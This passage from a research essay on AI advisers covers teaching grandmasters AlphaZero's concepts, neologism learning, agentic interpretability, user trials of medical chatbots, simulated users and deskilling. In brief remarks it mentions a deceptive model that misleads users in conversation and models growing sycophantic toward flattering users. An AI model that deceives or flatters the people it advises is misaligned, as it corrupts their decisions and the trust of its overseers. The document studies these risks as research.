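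Muttenthaler and colleagues, on the other hand, found that alignment usually helped. When their models had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. But the tests involved sorting things such as birds, flowers and pets into categories defined by people, which favours a representation based on how people judge similarity. Such a representation may have no advantage in predicting which patients will lose their hearing, where the right answer doesn't depend on how people group things.

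A team can measure how much accuracy its system loses on its own task when limited to named concepts. Suppose unrestricted ear-diagnosis software is right in 95% of cases, and a version limited to named concepts is right in 92%. If doctors can use the concepts to correct 6 wrong diagnoses in every 100 cases and change only 1 right one to a wrong one, they will reach 97% with the restricted version. That is better than the unrestricted software alone, but the team should compare it with the accuracy of doctors who use the unrestricted software. If those doctors score above 97%, the team should keep the system's extra distinctions and consider teaching them to the doctors.

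## Teaching the user concepts that only the system has

Suppose software has learned to predict from a photograph of the eardrum which children will still have trouble hearing a year later. It relies on a faint pattern that doctors have no name for, and it recommends treatment for a child whose ear looks healthy. Marking the pattern on the photograph won't enable the doctor to judge the recommendation, because the doctor doesn't know what the pattern means or what else could cause it. The doctor can take the advice on trust, or someone can teach them the pattern.

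Trusting the software is often good enough when the doctor knows nothing that it lacks. But suppose the doctor knows that a surgeon removed a drainage tube from this ear last month. The scar might be producing the pattern, and the doctor can't judge whether it is without having learned to recognise the pattern. Teaching helps most when users know relevant things that the software doesn't and the concept comes up often. An afternoon's study is worthwhile for a pattern that changes the right treatment for 50 children a year, but probably not for one that does so once in five years.

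Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. One objection they answer is that this gap will close by itself as systems grow. They reply that systems better than people will widen it, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. Another objection is that ordinary words can describe anything. They largely accept this, but point out that a long description can't replace a concept. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could hardly talk about houseboats.

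All this assumes that systems have useful concepts of their own. The best evidence comes from chess, and it is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from the internal activity of a Google DeepMind program that had learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold something better than the human concepts, but the lower accuracy doesn't prove that they contain new ones.

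### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that plays out many possible continuations. For any position, the search therefore provides a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity at each step of both kinds of line. They then looked for a set of weights, one for each number in the activity, that satisfied this condition at every step:

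sum of weight × activity in the preferred line ≥ sum of weight × activity in the worse line

If AlphaZero chooses a line because it has more of some feature, such as active pieces, the weights should identify that feature. For plans that avoid a feature, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the weights that satisfy the condition, the method selects those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero and keeps the concept simple.

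Here is a made-up case in which the activity consists of only three numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Worse line, after one move | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Worse line, after two moves | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Only A is higher in the preferred line both times, so a concept that gives weight to A alone is enough. The layers that the researchers searched in AlphaZero have 16,384 numbers each. They chose these layers because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity there than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'.

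This produces a list of weights without a name or description, and most such lists are useless. Some capture ideas that players already know, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the lists in two ways.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers collected positions where AlphaZero used it to choose a move. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on a concept's own positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, brief training on a few examples improved the student as much as 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

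To find out whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild its weights from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The measure is indirect, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

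### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues chose players at this level because they thought the concepts would be just within such players' reach. Each player studied three or four concepts, different from the other players'. They first solved puzzles alone, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

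| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster brought out a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly trivial pawn move weakened Black's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Strong players know every element of this plan, but the combination surprised them, and the grandmaster described a similar idea in another puzzle as "not natural". That player solved none of the four puzzles for this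 concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

All four players improved, but the sample is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small. Given how many scores rose and fell, it must be at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

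A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The researchers also taught the AI students with random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. The players may therefore have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is less likely for players who constantly look for hidden ideas. The puzzles after the lesson may also have been easier than those before it.

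The study, which its authors call a proof of concept, therefore supports a modest claim. Top experts can probably learn something useful from a system's internal concepts in a short time, from examples alone. It is not yet known whether the learning lasts or changes how they play. Ordinary users may need more than examples, because they know fewer of the elements that such a concept combines. A team that repeats the experiment with doctors should give half of them random cases with the system's answers, and test everyone on new cases some weeks later.

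### Giving a machine concept a name

Schut and colleagues could demonstrate the concepts, but they admit that their descriptions may not fully capture them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried to get a language model to put such concepts into words.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. For each word, they adjusted only its list until a request for "a [new word] answer" produced the kind of answer found in a set of 2,100 examples. The examples for one word were all single sentences, and those for another were all wrong answers. The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. Although it had seen no definition, it described the word for wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the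 prompt".

A model can easily make up such a description, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in place of the new word and checking whether the model behaved in the same way:

share of the effect reproduced = (change caused by the description) / (change shown in the examples)

When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". A request for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the word had seemed wrong. The examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" achieved 65% of the reduction needed to match them (27.1 of 41.7 sentences). It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, where it cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, a word that means something to language models that it doesn't mean to people.

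Across seven concepts, the new words reproduced 92% of the effect on average, longer descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. These results are good for controlling a model but less reassuring for teaching people, because a description can pass the test without telling a person anything useful. "Lack" is one example, and the full description of the word for wrong answers is another. That description reproduced 127% of the effect, and it called for single random words, strings of characters and refusals to engage, among other things. Following it produces bad answers, but a person who read it would expect gibberish rather than ordinary mistakes.

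Most of these concepts were also human ones that the researchers had picked in advance. The one closest to a machine's own concept was "likely", which describes answers that Gemini rates as more probable than an ordinary answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. They didn't test whether people could learn from the model what makes an answer likely. To use this method for an adviser, a team would have to show people the model's description of a concept and test whether they can sort new cases correctly.

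### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their move, but language models can answer questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability in interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. In most interpretability work, researchers examine a network's internal activity, as they did with AlphaZero and with the probes for a user's age and gender. In agentic interpretability, the model itself helps a person understand it.

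The proposal has three components. First, the system takes the initiative, for instance by offering an unrequested clarification. Second, the exchange runs over many turns, so explanations can build on each other. Third, the system and the user develop a mutual mental model, in which the system tracks what the user knows and misunderstands while the user forms a better picture of the system. Kim and colleagues argue that a system without a user model would have to guess what the person needs or explain everything at length.

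They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It then introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions. This would combine a user model, a new word and the kind of examples the grandmasters saw.

The example is hypothetical, as are the others in the paper, and published tests of such teaching with real people are scarce. It is also harder to test than a fixed explanation, because the user's replies shape what the system says next, so no two people get the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest asking people to predict how the concept applies to new cases, or measuring whether they improve at the task itself, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. They also suggest that language models could stand in for users during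 development. That would be quick but may be unreliable, because in Hong and Roth's experiments explanations helped language models far more than they helped people.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their idea relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could mislead its user in conversation, and even an honest exchange may miss important behaviour that an inspection would catch. They therefore recommend inspection for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. They also point out that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, much as fluent speakers can't state the grammar of their own language. One way to address this would be to question a model while altering its internal activity, and check whether its explanations match the effects of those changes.

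In *Position* (2025), Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the system, understandable to the person who receives it, and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde says researchers who study the inner mechanisms of neural networks have concentrated on faithfulness, and should treat interpretability as two-way communication. This includes what Ayonrinde calls concept enrichment, which means using the system's representations to teach people new concepts before or while explaining something to them.

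These needs suggest combining inspection, which is better at finding a concept, with conversation, which may be better at teaching it. A team could first extract the unnamed pattern from the ear software and collect photographs in which it is strong, weak or absent. A language model could then ask the doctor to sort a few of them. If the doctor kept confusing the pattern with scarring, the model could choose pairs of photographs that differ in only one of the two. The ear software, not the language model, would determine which answers were right, so the doctor's mistakes on new photographs would soon expose a fluent but false explanation. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, but each part of it exists.

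### Proofs that a computer can check

Chess players and doctors have to judge a system by its results. In mathematics, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. Mathematicians can then be certain that a theorem is true without having to trust the system, but they may have no idea why it is true, and the system still has to teach them.

Mathematicians want certainty from a proof, but they also want to understand why the theorem holds, because the idea behind one proof often helps with the next problem.

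Suppose an AI system proves that quantum computers can't solve a certain kind of problem much faster than ordinary ones, and Lean verifies the proof. How much the system needs to teach a user depends on what the user is trying to do, so it has to know their goal. Someone who designs quantum algorithms may need only the result, so that they don't look for a large speed-up on those problems, but someone who hopes to prove the next theorem needs to understand the idea behind the proof.

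A proof is probably easier to teach than one of AlphaZero's concepts, because it states each step in terms that experts already share. But a reader can agree with every line and still not see what makes the argument work. We can test whether they see it by setting them a new problem, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. A mathematician who can apply the proof's main idea to a related question, or say which step would fail under a weaker assumption, has learned something that a certificate from Lean doesn't provide.

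## Testing the adviser with real users

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested language models as medical assistants for the public in a randomised study with 1,298 participants. The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios. People who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*), and did no better than a control group without AI (*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, 2026). The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap.

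A system tested on its own is scored on complete, clearly written cases. A real user has to supply the facts that matter and then recognise the right answer in the reply. If users supplied those facts in 60% of conversations, the system answered 95% of these correctly, and users adopted 60% of the right answers, only 34% of conversations would succeed (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). These figures are invented, but they show how a system with excellent medical knowledge could produce a result like the one Bean and colleagues found. Poor descriptions of symptoms were only part of the problem in their study.

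In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured where such conversations fail. They turned 396 test questions, mostly on mathematics and physics, into conversations between online workers and either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then looked at conversations in which the user gave a wrong final answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. In 36% of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user didn't use it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users had usually not copied the question, and often left out something essential. Overall, a model's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people who used it.

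The difference between the models was also smaller when people used them. When tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but its users were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than Llama's.

Newer models can still give medical advice before asking enough questions. Hua and colleagues gave three models from 2026 the opening message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The imaginary patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be an emergency. All three models gave advice for treating an upset stomach at home, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. Across four such cases, 9 of the models' 12 first replies gave home-care advice. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12, but only one model then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. The patients were scripted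 and each case ran once per model, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### A trial that isolates the user model

To find out what an adviser adds, a team can assign users at random to different kinds of help and give everyone comparable cases. The system also does the cases alone. With made-up results, the comparison might look like this:

| Condition | Right decisions |
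|---|---|
| User alone | 55% |
| System alone | 62% |
| Ordinary advice | 60% |
| Advice with a scrambled user model | 61% |
| Advice with the user's own user model | 65% |

A scrambled user model is another person's model. The adviser uses it the same way it would use the user's own, so its messages are as long and as personal in tone, but they fit the wrong person. The random foils in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment served a similar purpose.

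In the example, users who get advice based on their own model score 10 points higher than they do alone. They also score 3 points higher than the system alone, so the pair achieves complementarity. Their score is 5 points higher than with ordinary advice, but the scrambled model also produces 1 of those points, which probably comes from something else, such as more detailed messages. The other 4 points depend on having the right person's model. If the scrambled version had also reached 65%, the team could drop the user model and keep whatever else had helped.

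When a test replaces the user's data with another person's, the choice of that person matters a great deal. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six of a user's earlier news articles and had it categorise a new one. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own articles and 69.2% with a random user's, but a random user also writes about different subjects. Accuracy was 75.8% with articles from a similar user and 78.4% with articles from several other users, matched by category and wording, so most of the apparent benefit of knowing the user came from knowing the topic.

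A team should therefore swap user models between similar people, such as two professors, to test whether the adviser has learned anything about the individual. If the team instead used a first-year resident's model to advise a professor, the advice would explain what fluid looks like to someone who has known for decades. A poor result would then show only that the adviser should know a user's seniority, which a single question could establish. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a finer test, which replaces single records in a user's profile with records of similar content from someone else.

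Romanova and colleagues also found that an unfair baseline can exaggerate the benefit of a user model. The history appeared to add 4.8 points when they hid it from a model trained to use it, but only 2.3 when they compared against a model trained to work without it. Ordinary advice in the trial should therefore come from a system designed to give it, not from the personalised adviser with its user model removed.

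The participants should also be new to the system. In the same study, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users whose data had helped to train the model, but by only 0.65 points for other users, a difference that could be due to chance. These experiments had no human participants, so the numbers themselves are weak evidence about advisers.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *PRISM-X*, where 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, people rated a model trained on their own past preferences 5.8 points above a generic one, and a model trained on everybody's pooled preferences 4.3 points above it. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points. A team with room for another test group could give that group advice based on the average user, because this might provide most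 of the benefit without storing anything about individual users.

A personal user model needs data, which the team has to collect before the trial starts. All participants should do the same practice cases, including those who will get ordinary advice. Otherwise the group with personalised advice may do better only because it has practised more.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that ordinary advice leads to 60% right decisions and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

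decisions per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The number 7.85 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 decisions per group.

That assumes independent decisions. But a good user is right more often than a poor one on all their cases, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than one decision by each of 20 people. The correction is:

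increase = 1 + (decisions per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The team therefore needs 1,470 × 1.95, or about 2,870 decisions per group, which takes about 143 people.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. At 0.2, the team would need 353 people per group, so it should estimate the correlation in a pilot study. Asking each person for more decisions is a weak substitute for recruiting more people. With a correlation of 0.05, going from 20 decisions each to 100 only reduces the number of people needed per group from 143 to about 87.

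The comparison with the scrambled user model needs more participants because the difference is smaller. To detect a difference of 4 percentage points, between 61% and 65%, the team needs about 223 people per group, or 892 across the four groups with human participants. If the user model adds only 2 points, the team needs about 880 per group. Many trials of personalised advice will be too small to detect a benefit of that size, so finding "no significant difference" in such a trial is not evidence that the user model is useless.

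Few hospitals can recruit hundreds of doctors. A study usually needs far fewer if each doctor works under several conditions, in random order and with different cases, so that doctors are compared with themselves. However, a doctor who learns something from one kind of advice will take it into the next condition, and researchers can no longer tell which kind of advice affected the doctor's skill.

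### What to measure

Users' overall accuracy can hide a serious problem, so the team should report accuracy separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. Comparing advised and unaided users on the cases the system got wrong shows how many correct answers users keep despite the advice. If the system is wrong on only 4 of every 20 cases, a study with groups of 143 people can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more on those cases. Adding more of them would help, but it would also make the system seem less accurate than it is, so users might trust it less.

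The time users take matters too. If an adviser raises accuracy by 5 percentage points but adds 30 seconds to each decision, users spend 50 more minutes on 100 decisions and get 5 more of them right. Those 10 extra minutes per additional right answer are well worth it when diagnosing cancer, but far too long when choosing a font.

To measure the use of private knowledge, the team can choose a random half of the cases and give users a fact about each one that the system lacks, then compare how much this improves accuracy with and without advice. The hiring experiment described earlier did something similar, but it put all the cases with private knowledge second, so the effect of the extra fact could be confused with the effect of experience. Mixing the cases avoids this problem. At the end, all users should judge some new cases without help, and ideally again a few weeks later.

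User ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people gave higher ratings to longer answers and, among answers of the same length, to more sycophantic ones. More encouragingly, they also preferred specific answers to generic ones. A team that selected its adviser by ratings alone might get one that is specific and flattering but doesn't improve its users' decisions.

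### Who gains from AI

The average gain can hide large differences between users. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Those who were best at solving the problems alone also did best with AI, but weaker problem-solvers gained the most. The gains were also larger on harder problems.

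Skill at working with AI was separate from skill at solving the problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to other people's perspectives did better with AI, but no better when working alone. The same person also got better replies when they took more account of the system's perspective. This fits the failures in Chang and colleagues' conversations, since a user who realises what information the system lacks is less likely to leave out an essential number.

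Riedl and Weidmann did not randomly assign theory of mind, so a related skill, such as clear writing, may explain part of the result. But a team can test directly whether an adviser that asks for missing facts helps users with weak theory of mind the most, as it should if users fail because they don't tell the system enough. The team should measure both abilities before the trial and report the gains for each kind of user, because an adviser that helps people who are good with chatbots may not help others.

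### Can simulated users replace people?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the user. In Bean and colleagues' study, tests with simulated patients did not predict how poorly real people would do, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. GPT-5.2, acting as the customer-service agent, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered order numbers and other details at once, rarely got angry, and wrote at length. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Telling a simulator to behave more like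 the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that a system's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a team that relied on them could miss an adviser's problems with those speakers.

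Simulated users are better at ranking systems than at predicting what an individual will prefer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. Its overall ratings of the four models closely matched the participants'. But after holding its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When shown the person's actual conversations, it did so 40% of the time, but it wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personal one. A trial of a user model has to detect that small difference between a personal and a general model.

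Judging personalised answers after the fact is also difficult. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether users would be satisfied with parts of research reports written for them. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

Simulated users behave more like real ones after training on real conversations. Before such training, Chang and colleagues' simulated user made too few human mistakes, and its accuracy on each question when working with GPT-4o correlated at 0.41 with real users' accuracy. Training raised the correlation to 0.63 on new questions. A team can use a simulator like this to find bugs and discard bad designs, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, and then test the remaining designs with people. It shouldn't use a simulator to decide whether the user model works, because the adviser would be modelling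 a simulated person whose misconceptions another language model had made up.

### Skill after weeks and months

An adviser can improve today's decisions while users gradually lose the ability to make them alone. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

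The doctors may have come to rely on the software to draw their attention to growths. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign the software at random, so a change in the mix of patients or another trend over the same months could also explain the fall. The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with software that marks growths later performed better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study had only six doctors, too few to settle the question. Still, the two results are compatible, because the software could teach beginners what to look for and also let experts look less carefully.

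Studies outside medicine also suggest that people can do better work with AI without learning more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) describes a four-month study in which people who had relied on AI did worse than the control group once they had to work without it. In another study it cites, students who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than other students but did not learn significantly more.

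A team can monitor whether users are losing skill by having them do a few cases without advice every month and comparing them with a randomly chosen group that never gets advice. If unaided accuracy falls from 60% to 57% among the adviser's users but rises from 60% to 62% in the other group, the adviser has left its users' unaided accuracy 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Even if the adviser is nearly always available, users need this skill to notice when it is wrong, so the team should also check whether they catch fewer of its errors than they used to.

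### When the adviser becomes a partner

People may work with the same adviser for years. Collins, Wong and colleagues point out that people stay in a human partnership because it feels fair, because they keep learning from each other, or because they enjoy it. A good mentor also tries to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them. Collins, Wong and colleagues therefore want researchers who study long collaborations to ask people whether the work was respectful, dignified, fair and even fun, as well as checking whether they completed the task.

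Such measures could reveal problems that measuring accuracy alone would miss. For example, a doctor might switch off an adviser that corrects them in front of a patient, even if it is right every time. Users may also care how the adviser learns about them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated learning from preferences they had stated as more acceptable than learning from traits the system had inferred (74 against 53 on a 100-point scale).

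But flattery can also feel respectful. In the same study's real conversations, sycophancy by either the user or the model tended to increase the other's sycophancy in the next turn, which could become a serious problem over years. Measures of the relationship should therefore supplement measures of accuracy and skill. Collins, Wong and colleagues also leave open whether an AI system can be a partner in the full sense. People may put so much into a partnership partly because they believe the other person has a mind of their own and has chosen to stay.

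When a trial goes badly, the pattern of failure often indicates which of the three requirements for an adviser was not met:

| Symptom | Requirement that probably failed |
|---|---|
| A similar person's user model works just as well as the user's own | The system understands the user |
| Users accept a correction but repeat the mistake | The system understands the user |
| Users accept right and wrong advice equally often | The user understands the system |
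| Users stop using what only they know once they see the advice | The user understands the system |
| Users agree with the stated facts but reject the conclusion, or keep correcting the same term | Both understand the world (their concepts differ) |
| The system is wrong on the same cases as its users | Both understand the world (the system has the same gaps as its users) |
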